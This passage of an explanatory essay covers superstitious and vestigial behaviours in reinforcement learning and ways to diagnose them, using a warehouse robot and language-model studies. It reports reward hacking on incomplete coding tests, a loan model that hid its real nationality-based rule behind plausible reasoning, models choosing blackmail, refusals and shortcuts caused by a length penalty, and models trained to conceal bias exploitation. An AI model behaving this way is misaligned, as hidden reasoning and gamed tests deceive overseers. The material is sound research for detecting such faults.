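The students also predicted whether each patient would recover, and these predictions did improve. The true recovery rate was 75% with or without the drug. Over the first 48 patients, students predicted recovery for 82% of those who took the drug and 50% of those who did not. Near the end of the long session, students predicted recovery for 86% and 73%, respectively. They had nearly learned how often patients recovered without the drug, but they rated the drug no lower.

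One explanation is that people give too little weight to recoveries without the drug. If they gave those recoveries only 60% of their proper weight, for example, the drug would seem to have an effect of 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.30. Seeing more patients would not change this, because both recovery rates stay the same. Asking people about the drug along the way did help. The first group went on to see all 288 patients and rated the drug after every 48, and their average rating ended at 44. Each time, they also estimated the recovery rates with and without the drug, which may have made them compare the two.

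These are beliefs about a drug that the students could not choose to withhold, whereas *Behavior and illusions* reports an experiment on what people do. Participants could click a coloured rectangle. When it was one colour, points arrived whether or not they clicked, and when it was the other, no points arrived. Ten people worked alone for three sessions of about six and a half minutes. Most clicked less over time, and the median rate fell by about a third. Their median rating of their own control fell from 5 out of 10 to 0.

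Another 28 people took part in four chains. The first person in each chain was an actor, who clicked whenever the points colour was showing. Each participant watched the person before them and then took over. The clicking continued to the end of every chain, and people later in a chain tended to click faster. *Behavior and illusions* concludes that social learning helped to maintain the superstition.

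Each person in a chain did the task only once, for three to six minutes, so they had less time to give up clicking than the people working alone. The chains show that a habit can survive if new learners pick it up before the old ones abandon it. OpenAI's creature words spread to a later model in a similar way, through examples that earlier models wrote.

### Reasoning that outlives its use

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that language models keep useless habits of their own. A model trained by reinforcement may go on writing reasoning that it no longer needs, much as some animals keep organs that have lost their function. The main test of this idea uses a model trained by Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*

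The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read descriptions of loan applicants, wrote an assessment and then recommended approval or rejection. Half of the applicants were Canadian and half were American. The reward was highest when the model approved Canadians and rejected Americans, whatever their finances. Fixed rules calculated the reward from the finished answer, so it was neither learned nor dense.

The model learned the rule within about 150 updates, and after training it followed the rule for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. Its explanations cited jobs, debts and income, but never nationality. When a Canadian spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, the model wrote that this was a minor concern, but for an American with identical details it wrote that the risk of default was relatively high.

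In Biddulph's explanation, some answers early in training happen to recommend approving a Canadian applicant, and the update makes all the text in them more likely, including remarks about steady employment. Meanwhile the model learns to get the right recommendation directly from the applicant's nationality. Once it can do this, the remarks make no difference to the reward, so nothing pushes the model to drop them. Biddulph expects the mix of reasoning at that point to be "ossified forever".

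The loan experiment is a weak test of whether the habits last forever, because training lasted at most 300 updates, with a step size that shrank towards the end. The method also penalised the model for moving away from its starting policy, which already wrote assessments of this kind. Up to 0.5 of the maximum reward of 3 was for using the required format, which included a section for reasoning, so the model had some incentive to keep that section, though not to fill it with several paragraphs about debt.

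### Answering without the reasoning

If the reasoning is a leftover habit, the model should not need it. Arditi tested this for Biddulph by forcing the model to begin its reply with the recommendation.

| Condition | Agreement with the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Forced answer, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Forced answer, prompt that does not ask for reasoning | 81.3% |

Guessing would score 50%. A model that reliably gave the right recommendation for 47% of applicants and guessed the rest would score about 73.6%, and one that did so for 63% would score about 81.3%. The model could evidently apply much of the rule without writing anything first.

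The drop is harder to interpret. Biddulph attributes it to unfamiliar conditions, since the model had always written reasoning before answering. The model did better with the changed prompt, which supports this explanation because that prompt gave no extra information about the applicants and only made the forced answer less odd. But a model that relied on its reasoning would also do worse without it. Taken at face value, the results give a contingency between reasoning and a correct recommendation of 0.995 − 0.736 = 0.26, or 0.18 with the changed prompt, both well above zero.

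Another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the model did use its written reasoning. They took 1,200 answers whose reasoning did not mention nationality, swapped the applicant's nationality, kept the reasoning fixed and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all would have changed if they had depended only on nationality.

A commenter on the post suggested that the two results are compatible because the model may choose a recommendation based on the nationality, write a justification that fits, and then take its final answer from the justification because that is easy and has always worked. The reasoning would then affect the answer even though the model didn't need it to choose one. When Arditi let the model add to the fixed reasoning, the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. When he deleted the second half of the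 reasoning and let the model continue, the share fell to 37%. The commenter predicted that with longer or more varied training, the model would stop relying on its own text.

A fairer test would compare models that had each practised their own way of answering. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, training a smaller Qwen model on 40 puzzle-like tasks and rewarding only the final answer. To measure whether the reasoning mattered, they cut it short at each point and checked how much the probability of the model's answer changed. After training, the reasoning barely mattered in 18 of the 40 tasks. It tended to remain unimportant in tasks where it had mattered little before training.

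Yu and colleagues then trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect and an outside model could not recover the answer from it, the direct models did about as well as the models that reasoned, or slightly better. On the remaining tasks, the models that reasoned were 18 percentage points ahead on average. These results are better evidence than the loan experiment that some reasoning survives training without helping and that other reasoning is needed.

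Useless reasoning sometimes disappears. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to produce a final answer after reading several candidate answers. Their reasoning shrank quickly during training, often until they only repeated the reasoning template. Training a model without any reasoning made its results slightly worse. The paper suggests that the models needed little detailed reasoning because they already had the candidate answers. But training doesn't remove reasoning just because it is useless, so something in the training presumably also favoured shorter text.

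### What a small cost does

The two-action robot shows where such pressure could come from. Suppose each turn takes a little time and the engineers subtract a small amount c from the reward for it. This is the scorer's bonus for turning in reverse, so the formula for the log-odds d is the same with a minus sign:

average change in d = −2αp(1 − p)c

If c is zero, the habit strengthens or weakens only by chance, so further training does not steadily remove it. Stopping the reward would not remove it either. Every attempt would then earn less than the baseline, so the update would weaken whichever option the robot had just chosen, and on average these changes would cancel out. Unlike a pigeon, which can stand still when its food stops, the robot must always choose one of the two options.

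When c is positive, the push is always against the turn. Its strength depends on p(1 − p), which is small when the robot almost always turns. The table assumes a step size of 0.5 and treats every update as equal to the average.

| How often the robot turns at first | Updates to reach 50% with c = 0.02 | Updates to reach 50% with c = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 660 | 6,600 |
| 99% | 5,400 | 54,000 |
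| 99.9% | 51,000 | 510,000 |

A robot that starts out making the turn in 99.9% of attempts spends about nine-tenths of the time it takes to lose the habit getting down to 99%. It can learn that skipping the turn earns slightly more reward only by skipping it, which at first happens about once in 1,000 attempts. If each update uses 100 attempts, about nine updates in ten include no skipped turn to compare with the rest. A habit that took hold early may therefore look permanent even though it reduces reward. Biddulph mentions the extreme case in a footnote, where a policy has lost so much variety that it stays stuck with an inferior solution.

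GRPO magnifies a small penalty for the turn just as it magnifies a small bonus, provided that at least one attempt in the group skips the turn and the attempts don't differ in other ways. If every attempt includes the turn, GRPO can't help remove it.

The remedy for lost exploration is to make the robot skip the turn more often during training. The engineers could add an entropy bonus, or they could block the turn in some attempts, as they did when testing it, and train on the results.

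### Charging for length

In written reasoning, the obvious drawback of a useless habit is added length. A commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if training penalised length heavily, rewarded only the outcome and used the same kind of questions as the test. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, and had already said so in a footnote.

Biddulph worries that the penalty might also teach a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, which would make its reasoning harder to monitor. In the loan experiment, Biddulph expects the penalty would probably lead the model to write no reasoning at all. The reasoning it writes now is an unreliable guide to how it decides, but Biddulph compares it to a fossil that may still show what the model used to consider.

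Lost exploration is also less of a problem for a length penalty than for a penalty on the robot's turn. Even when a model always writes reasoning, the length varies slightly between attempts, so training can reinforce the shorter ones from the start and gradually reduce the text.

*side effects of length penalty in rl* tried this with Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. The experimenters penalised correct answers based on their length relative to other answers in the same group, measured in standard deviations. The trained model took lazy shortcuts more often and refused more requests in tests involving fraud or deception. They found no critically bad side-effects, which is somewhat reassuring about Biddulph's worry, though a test on one small model isn't enough to settle it.

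A relative penalty of this kind keeps pushing the model to shorten answers that are already short, because answers of 28, 30 and 32 tokens differ by the same number of standard deviations as answers of 280, 300 and 320. The model then stops cutting only when it loses correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several ways of controlling length and found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate length, in both mathematics and programming. A length penalty applies to useful and useless reasoning alike, so a strong one will remove some of each.

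Yu and colleagues instead tried to make the reasoning useful by adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer, measured as before. The reasoning came to affect the answer more, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the reward for correct answers alone.

### Changing the reward during training

More training on an unchanged reward can make an agent less flexible. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task and checked whether the agent kept taking actions suited to the old one. Ordinary reinforcement learning made this more likely in all three simulated environments. Adding an objective that taught the agent to tell tasks apart made it less likely.

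Changing the reward can remove a habit quickly when the habit lowers the new reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on the share of tests its programs passed. The tests were incomplete, and the model learned to exploit the gaps. After about 180 training steps, 40% of its answers passed most of these tests but failed nearly all of a complete set. This is reward hacking, and the reward came from running programs, not from a learned model. But the experimenters then copied the model and continued training the copies on different rewards, and the same sort of test is needed for the robot's turn.

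With the complete tests as the reward, the exploits fell from 40% to 6% of answers within 20 steps, and later to 3%. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues restored the faulty tests without telling the model. Exploits returned to 25% of answers after 22 steps, whereas they had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

The formula for the robot helps explain both changes. An exploit earned almost nothing under the complete tests, so each one gave up a lot of reward, and when 40% of answers were exploits the model was still trying plenty of alternatives. At 3%, exploits were still frequent enough for the faulty reward to strengthen the habit again. The model had also kept the relevant abilities. When asked about faulty programs, it could still identify them as wrong, predict that the incomplete tests would pass them and explain why, about as often as before the change.

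Another copy received a random number between 0 and 1 as its reward, much like the pigeons whose food stopped depending on what they did. Its exploit-like answers also fell to between 4% and 7%, and over 70 steps its ability to explain exploits dropped most of the way back to the level of an honest model. The two-action formula predicts no average change under random rewards, so it must leave something out. Perhaps an exploit needs several particular lines of code, and random updates are more likely to break that sequence than preserve it. A single movement like the robot's turn might be less fragile.

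Having control over rewards may also help a model learn its next task. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical small language models. One model's rewards depended on its answers, and its partner received the same rewards whatever it answered. In every pair, the model whose answers had mattered learned a new task faster. Models trained without any reward signal learned about as slowly as the partners, so the difference seems to come from the benefit of control, with no sign that the unrelated rewards did harm. The study did not test whether earlier control also helps a model give up an old habit, but the same paired design could be used to do so.

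## How to detect a useless behaviour and find its cause

The engineers need to find out why the robot turns before they choose a remedy, because the cause determines whether further training will remove the turn. They can list the behaviours that became more common during training, check whether each affects the task, check whether it affects the reward, and then compare training runs to find the cause.

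### Step one: list the candidates

Engineers usually save copies of a policy as it trains. They can run each copy for a few hundred deliveries, cut the recordings into short movements, group similar ones and count them. Any movement that became more frequent is a candidate, even a plainly useful one such as reaching for a box. With a language model, they can count words, phrases or types of reasoning step. OpenAI's figures for "goblin" came from counts like these.

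Counts show how often the robot turns but not when. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Carmel and Katz, 2023) describes a way to find out. An expert labels examples of an agent's actions as desirable or undesirable, and a program fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that predicts the labels. One agent in the paper controlled how fast a computer sent data over a network, and sometimes slowed down when conditions were almost perfect. A tree about five questions deep was small enough for people to read. For the robot, a tree might show that it turns only when a forklift is in view, and the engineers would then know that tests in an empty aisle would miss the behaviour.

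Another method is to look for moments when the agent's choice doesn't seem to matter. StateMask, described in *RICE* (2024), trains a second network to pick time steps at which a random action can replace the agent's own while the final reward stays nearly the same. The agent's actions at those steps are candidates for superstition in the strict sense. This method would miss a turn that raises the progress score, because replacing the turn lowers the reward. The engineers could catch such turns by training the second network to preserve the number of deliveries rather than the reward.

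If the reward was fitted to human preferences, the preference data is also worth searching. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. On RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, it found the known effects of length and formatting without being told to look for them. In one part of the benchmark, none of its 95 candidate features were confirmed. That part may contain no such features, or the method may have been unable to express them.

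### Step two: block the behaviour

Even a perfect success rate may not show which cue an agent responds to. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to fetch a reward pill from the left or right end of a simulated maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B trained with every combination of floor and pill position. In the mazes A had trained in, both agents went to the correct end at least 98.7% of the time. When the experimenters varied the pill's position independently of the floor, B still succeeded 99.6% of the time, but A succeeded only about half the time because it was using the floor to choose which way to go.

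For the robot, the equivalent experiment is to block the turn in a random half of attempts and compare deliveries. The number of attempts needed in each half is roughly

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / Δ²

Here p is the usual success rate and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many attempts, the engineers have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. At a success rate of 90%, p(1 − p) is 0.09, which gives these numbers:

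| Smallest change to detect | Attempts with the turn | Attempts without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 144 | 144 |
| 5 points | about 580 | about 580 |
| 1 point | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| 0.2 points | 360,000 | 360,000 |

The engineers' earlier test, with 200 attempts each way, could reliably detect only a change of about 8.5 points. Even an effect as small as the one in the last row can matter. If a delivery is worth 50 and a turn subtracts 0.1, the turn makes up for its penalty once it prevents one failure in 500, or 0.2 points. A warehouse is unlikely to run the 720,000 attempts needed to rule that out. In practice, "useless" has to mean that any benefit is smaller than a limit the engineers chose beforehand.

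The test needs far fewer attempts in a simulator, which can start two attempts from exactly the same state. The engineers let the robot turn in one and block the turn in the other. Most pairs will end the same way, and only the pairs that end differently give information about the turn's effect. If a share d of pairs end differently, detecting a change of Δ takes about 8 × d / Δ² pairs. With d at 4%, detecting a one-percentage-point change takes 3,200 pairs, or 6,400 attempts instead of the 28,800 needed without pairing.

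Testing more candidates makes a coincidental false alarm more likely. With 20 useless movements and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 keeps this chance below 5%, but raises the number of attempts needed to detect a five-point change from about 580 to about 1,080 in each condition.

### When the block itself causes the failure

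Blocking a useless turn can make it look useful, because the robot may drop boxes simply because it has never practised reaching from its new position. One control is to interrupt the robot for the same length of time at some other point, without stopping a turn. If it delivers 90% of boxes normally, 80% with the turn blocked and 81% with the other interruption, most of the ten-point loss probably comes from being interrupted. Another control is to block the turn but place the robot in the position it would have reached by turning. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly replays recorded actions to bring a *Super Mario Bros.* agent to a chosen point before letting it take over. The most thorough control is to let the robot practise without the turn. One copy trains for a while with the turn blocked, and another trains for just as long with the turn allowed, so that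 extra training can't explain any difference between them.

The turn may also help the robot remember something. Déletang and colleagues point out that agents sometimes store information in their surroundings, such as in their own position, and that observation alone can't reveal this. They suggest changing the suspected part of the surroundings halfway through a task. If the robot uses its orientation after a turn to remember which shelf to visit, rotating it a few degrees should send it to the wrong one. A similar test could show whether the agents in *Invest* used their walk to the corner to keep time.

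Written reasoning is similarly difficult to test, because cutting it short also puts the model in an unfamiliar format, as in the forced-answer test on the loan model. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses neutral filler to separate the effect of losing the reasoning from the effect of the unfamiliar format. In a model that decides whether to intervene, cutting the reasoning changed many decisions, but disrupting the format alone pushed the model towards what it would do without reasoning. Restoring the first half of the real reasoning had a modest but reliable effect beyond that of filler.

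An edit can also understate how much the reasoning matters. *Thought Branches* (2025) replaced sentences in the reasoning of models deciding, for example, whether to blackmail someone. Replacements written by hand or taken from other models had effects close to zero. They often fitted the surrounding text badly, and the models ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. Replacements generated by the same model at the same point had much larger effects, and replacing some sentences this way stopped blackmail altogether. This is a reason to replace the robot's turn with another action the policy itself sometimes takes at that point, if there is one.

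Null results can also be misleading when reasoning steps are redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single step rarely mattered, apparently because the model could recover the answer from the others. To allow for redundancy, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) test each step twice in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately and record how much the probability of its original answer changes. They then repeat the test with all the earlier steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two effects.

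For example, altering a step might lower the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.70 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255. Based on the first test alone, the step would have seemed to do nothing. Quanta Magazine's reported figure, that 30% to 60% of reasoning steps have minimal causal impact, comes from this method. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) makes targeted changes to the model's parameters instead of the text, then measures how the model's confidence in the answer changes.

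### Step three: measure the effect on the reward

The same blocked attempts can show whether the turn affects the progress score. This usually takes far fewer attempts, because a score varies less than an outcome that is either success or failure. Suppose the total scores of successful deliveries have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the turn adds 0.02. The sample-size formula, with the variance in place of p(1 − p), gives

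16 × 0.05² / 0.02² = 100

A hundred deliveries each way are therefore enough to detect the bonus. The two results together place the turn in one of four cells:

| | Affects the learned reward | Doesn't affect the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects the task** | The reward responds to something real. Check that it responds in the right direction. | The reward misses something real. Training may lose a useful habit or keep a harmful one. |
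| **Doesn't affect the task** | Superstition in the wide sense. Correct the scorer. | Superstition in the strict sense. Look for chance or an earlier habit. |

In the top left cell, the direction of each effect matters. A behaviour that harms deliveries but raises the score is reward hacking, or close to it. If a behaviour helps deliveries but lowers the score, training is removing a behaviour the engineers want to keep.

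If attempts with a turn score higher, the scorer may still not be responding to the turn itself, because the rest of the attempt may also have gone differently. The engineers can edit the turn out of a recorded clip and score it again, but editing leaves its own traces. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this problem in text. When a language model rewrote answers to change one quality, such as sentiment, it also tended to correct spelling mistakes. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite the answer a second time to restore the original quality, and compares the two rewritten versions, both of which have corrected spelling.

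The same idea works with clips. Suppose the original clip, with the turn, scores 0.80. The engineers edit the turn out and the clip scores 0.81, then they edit it back in and the clip scores 0.83. The two edited clips differ by 0.83 − 0.81 = 0.02, which is the bonus for the turn. The editing itself added 0.83 − 0.80 = 0.03, which is why the turn seems to lower the score when the original is compared with the edited clip without it. The method assumes that editing adds the same amount to the score whether the turn is removed or put back.

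### Audits of reward models

Paired audits apply this comparison to many features at once. The audit that most closely matches the table is in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), which used a reward model and a separate judge to score pairs of answers that differed in one feature. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, the leading one on RewardBench2. It gave each answer a single score, so its reward was learned but not dense. The judge was a strong language model used in place of human raters. The paper counted a feature as a bias if it raised the reward but the judge preferred answers without it.

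One language model proposed features, and after each round of scoring another suggested variations on the most promising. The search produced 17 final candidates, 10 of which held up on new questions. The strangest was putting three spaces between words, which raised the reward for answers to political questions. An engineer probably wouldn't have thought to test this, but the search reached it by starting from spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward. Invented details about fictitious events also raised the reward, although the judge preferred those answers in only 15.6% of pairs.

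One candidate bias that failed the audit is more like the robot's turn. Ending an answer to a programming question with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward, but the judge didn't clearly object to it. A search for biases that people dislike will tend to miss harmless habits like this, so the engineers would have to search for features that affect the reward but don't matter to the judge.

A behaviour's effect on the reward can also depend on context. Adding lists to answers made almost no difference to the reward across a broad mix of questions (0.02) but raised it by 2.30 when users asked for how-to guides. If the warehouse engineers only looked at their scorer's average over all aisles, they could miss a bonus that it gives only in narrow ones.

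Convincing explanations of a reward are often wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then tested the feature each explanation named. Adding the feature to the worse answer had to raise its score, and removing it from the better answer had to lower its score. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests between 35% and 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. A smaller model trained on the test results reached 48% at best. An engineer who guesses from a few clips that the reward model gives higher scores for turns should therefore expect to be wrong fairly often.

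Each new reward model is worth auditing because these faults persist. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence, along with new ones involving model-specific styles and answer order.

### Saliency maps and the EPIC distance

A saliency map marks which parts of an input most affect a model's output. The gradient version measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Tien and colleagues used such maps to examine the reward that made their simulated arm spin. The engineers might see the map highlight the area around the shelf's edge in the robot's camera image during a turn, and conclude that the policy is using the turn to look at the shelf.

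*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) gives good reasons not to rely on saliency maps alone. The researchers reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some claims of their own on agents trained on Atari game scores, which are not learned rewards and, in most games, are not given at every step.

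In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the map highlighted a gap in the wall, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. But when the experimenters moved the gap sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably follow it. In *Amidar*, a maze game, the maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The experimenters changed the displayed score in four ways, for instance by resetting it or varying it at random. The agent then played worse to differing degrees, which showed that it depended on the score. The maps hardly changed, so they gave little idea of how much the score mattered to the agent. The displayed score has no effect on the game, so relying on it was something like a sensory superstition, although in a game that always runs the same way the score might also have served as a clock.

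The EPIC distance compares two whole reward functions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced it as a way to judge a learned reward without training a policy on it. The first stage removes any potential-based shaping, by adjusting each reward for the average rewards available from the states before and after the step. The second computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

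distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance runs from 0 to 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that rewards count as equivalent if they differ only in shaping, scale or a constant. In the original experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well the resulting policies performed, even in new environments.

EPIC distance is poorly suited to finding a small bonus. Suppose the true reward, after canonicalization, has a standard deviation of 0.1 across steps, and the scorer matches it except for an extra 0.02 on the tenth of steps that contain a turn. If turns are unrelated to the rest of the reward, the extra has a standard deviation of 0.006. The correlation is then 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.006²), or about 0.998, and the distance is about 0.03. The scorer looks nearly perfect by this measure, but a bonus of this size is enough to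 make turning a habit.

EPIC is more useful for rejecting a bad scorer than for approving a good one. Without the true reward, the engineers could only use it to compare scorers with each other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's first stage evaluates a learned reward on steps unlike those it was trained on, where its values are inaccurate. The original EPIC paper proved a limit on how much a policy can lose when the distance is small, but *STARC* (2023) later proved that no metric of this type is sound, meaning that the loss can still be large relative to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies.

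### Step four: compare training runs

If the turn affects neither deliveries nor the score, it probably came from chance or from a habit the robot already had. The engineers can separate these by repeating the training, changing one thing at a time:

| What differs between the runs | If the cause is chance | If the habit was already there | If the scorer rewards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed | Habits differ | Same habit | Same habit |
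| The starting policy | Habits differ | Habit changes with the policy | Same habit |
| The scorer | Habits differ | Same habit | Habit changes with the scorer |

Testing two starting policies with each of two scorers, using five seeds per combination, takes 20 runs. If half of all robots pick up the turn by chance, all five robots in a given combination would have it only 1 time in 32. To compare the starting policies more cleanly, the engineers can train both on the same attempts and rewards, as in the coin-flip experiments on saved versions of OLMo.

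The engineers should also check whether the policy made the turn before reward training. If the turn doesn't appear in 300 attempts, its rate is probably below 1%, because a turn made in 1% of attempts would be absent from all 300 only about 5% of the time. Even a rarer turn could still show up during training, which runs through far more than 300 attempts.

Real results will be less tidy than the table, because a habit with a definite cause can still vary in frequency between runs. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), a language model received a large hand-written bonus for answering one nonsense word with another. In three runs with identical settings, the trained models did so on 100%, 40% and 70% of test questions. An engineer who saw only those figures might have attributed the habit to chance rather than to the bonus.

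If the evidence points to the scorer, its preference may come from the comparisons it was fitted to or from the pretrained model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma had different value biases, and traced the differences to the underlying language models. The differences persisted when the experimenters trained new reward models using the same source and amount of preference data. The warehouse engineers could fit scorers to the same comparisons using two different vision models. If only one scorer rewards turns, its vision model may be the source, and collecting more comparisons may be the wrong first step.

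### Three tests from the animal laboratory

Psychologists use three procedures to test whether reward maintains a behaviour. In contingency degradation, they give extra rewards that don't depend on the behaviour until reward is equally likely with and without it, which brings ΔP to zero. In an omission schedule, the behaviour cancels a reward, as when Williams and Williams's pigeons lost food by pecking. In a yoked control, a second animal receives the same rewards at the same times as its partner, whatever it does.

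The first two are easy to run on copies of the robot. Suppose it turns in 90% of attempts and the score gives turning a bonus of 0.02. One copy continues as before, a second receives the bonus whether or not it turns, and a third receives it only when it doesn't. With a step size of 0.5 and every update equal to the average, the two-action formula predicts:

| Training | Reward with a turn | Reward without a turn | Turning after 1,000 updates |
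|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.02 | 1.00 | 96% |
| Contingency degradation | 1.02 | 1.02 | 90% |
| Omission | 1.00 | 1.02 | 20% |

The middle row differs from what usually happens in animals, whose earned habits tend to decline once the reward comes regardless of what they do. A policy doesn't tend to drop an action when the alternative earns the same reward, so a turn that persists under contingency degradation isn't evidence against the scorer being the cause. The informative comparison is with the unchanged copy, whose turning keeps increasing.

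The robot may keep turning under the omission schedule for several reasons. It may skip the turn too rarely to learn that skipping it earns a bonus. The turn may help deliveries enough to earn more reward than the bonus the robot loses by turning. Or something outside the trained policy may cause the turn, such as the software that converts the policy's commands into wheel movements, in which case no reward would stop it.

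In a yoked test, it is better to yoke only the disputed part of the reward, here the turning bonus. Both robots earn normal rewards for everything else, but the second receives the bonus whenever its partner turns. Giving it all of its partner's rewards would ruin its ability to deliver boxes, because its rewards would no longer depend on its grasps. If only the first robot turns more and more, its own control over the bonus is the cause. Copies of a policy suit this design better than animals because they start out identical, but the engineers still need several pairs, since the copies will sample different actions.

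Ingvarsson and Fernandez argue that experiments with free rewards have to record many behaviours, not just the one under study. The same applies to agents trained on learned dense rewards. A robot that stops turning under an omission schedule may have started raising its arm instead, and a program that counts only turns would wrongly show that the useless behaviour had stopped.

### Tracing a habit to training attempts

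Methods for training-data attribution try to identify which attempts taught the robot to turn, usually by comparing the update from each training example with the change that would make the behaviour more likely. Most of these methods assume a fixed data set, but a robot that turns more after one update will also record more turns for the next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles this by analysing only the most recent batch. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the analysis over several rounds of training, based on what would happen if one attempt were left out.

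Leaving out an early attempt can mean two things. The engineers could delete it and keep all the later attempts as they were, or delete it and let the robot collect new ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that these can give different answers when a learner influences its own later data. If the turn spread through Skinner's loop, only collecting new attempts would show how much an early coincidence mattered.

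Nautiyal tested several attribution methods on the nonsense word, where it was known which attempts had received the bonus. Over three runs, about 40% of the attempts the methods picked had received it, compared with 9% by guessing. Ranking the attempts by the size of the update alone, without reference to the word, did about as well. Both approaches found the training steps in which the model learned something, but within those steps neither was better than guessing at which attempts were responsible. This was unavoidable because all the attempts in a step shared a single update.

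Scoring newly generated answers one by one, with a correction for fluency, gave inconclusive results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three models. On a fresh set of answers from the second model, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Nautiyal concludes that no single run of such an analysis is reliable. Focusing on the nonsense word's tokens instead of the whole answer looked more promising.

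Retraining worked better. In a closely matched set-up, leaving out the attempts that had received the bonus reduced use of the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while leaving out the same number of random attempts had no effect. Engineers can only use this method if they already suspect a particular cause. It is also less suited to causes spread across many attempts. If the scorer adds 0.02 to the score for every turn, thousands of attempts each contribute a little and none stands out, whereas if the robot acquired the turn by chance, a few early attempts may have made most of the difference.

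### Planting a habit

The nonsense word also shows how the engineers can test their own procedure. They can train one copy of the robot with a reward bonus of 0.02 for raising its arm, then give the recordings to a colleague who doesn't know about the bonus. If the colleague misses the raised arm, finding only the turn in the original robot is weak evidence that it has no other useless behaviours. Wang and colleagues similarly checked their search for biases by inserting some artificially. For language models, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a model for auditors to practise on, trained to exploit known biases of reward models while concealing that it does so.

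## What happens when conditions differ from training

Suppose the engineers find that the turn is useless but harmless in their warehouse. One view is that they can leave it alone because it doesn't affect deliveries. The agents that walked to a corner in *Invest*, for example, still played well. The opposite view is that the habit is a warning. The engineers measured its effect only in conditions like those of training, and it may affect deliveries in another warehouse. The habit also shows that training strengthened something that didn't cause success, and the same may have happened elsewhere in the policy, where it is harder to see.

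### Three routes to harm

A habit that was harmless in training can become harmful in other conditions. Suppose the turn is safe in an open aisle but makes the robot hit a shelf in 2% of pick-ups in a narrow one. At 500 pick-ups a day, that is ten collisions a day. If a collision only loses the delivery, the success rate falls from 90% to about 88%, which may go unnoticed. But if each collision does damage worth 50 deliveries, the turn loses an average of 0.02 × 50 = 1 delivery per pick-up, which is more than the average pick-up is worth.

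An ordinary test could easily miss this. If 5% of pick-ups take place in narrow aisles, the overall collision rate is 0.1%, and a test of 200 pick-ups has only an 18% chance of including a collision. A test of 150 pick-ups in narrow aisles alone would have a 95% chance.

Further training in the narrow aisle may not help much if the scorer still gives the turn a bonus of 0.02. If a collision earns nothing and every other attempt succeeds, an attempt with a turn earns 0.98 × 1.02 = 0.9996 on average, compared with 1.00 without one. With a difference this small, the robot would need about 33,000 updates to go from turning 90% of the time to 50%.

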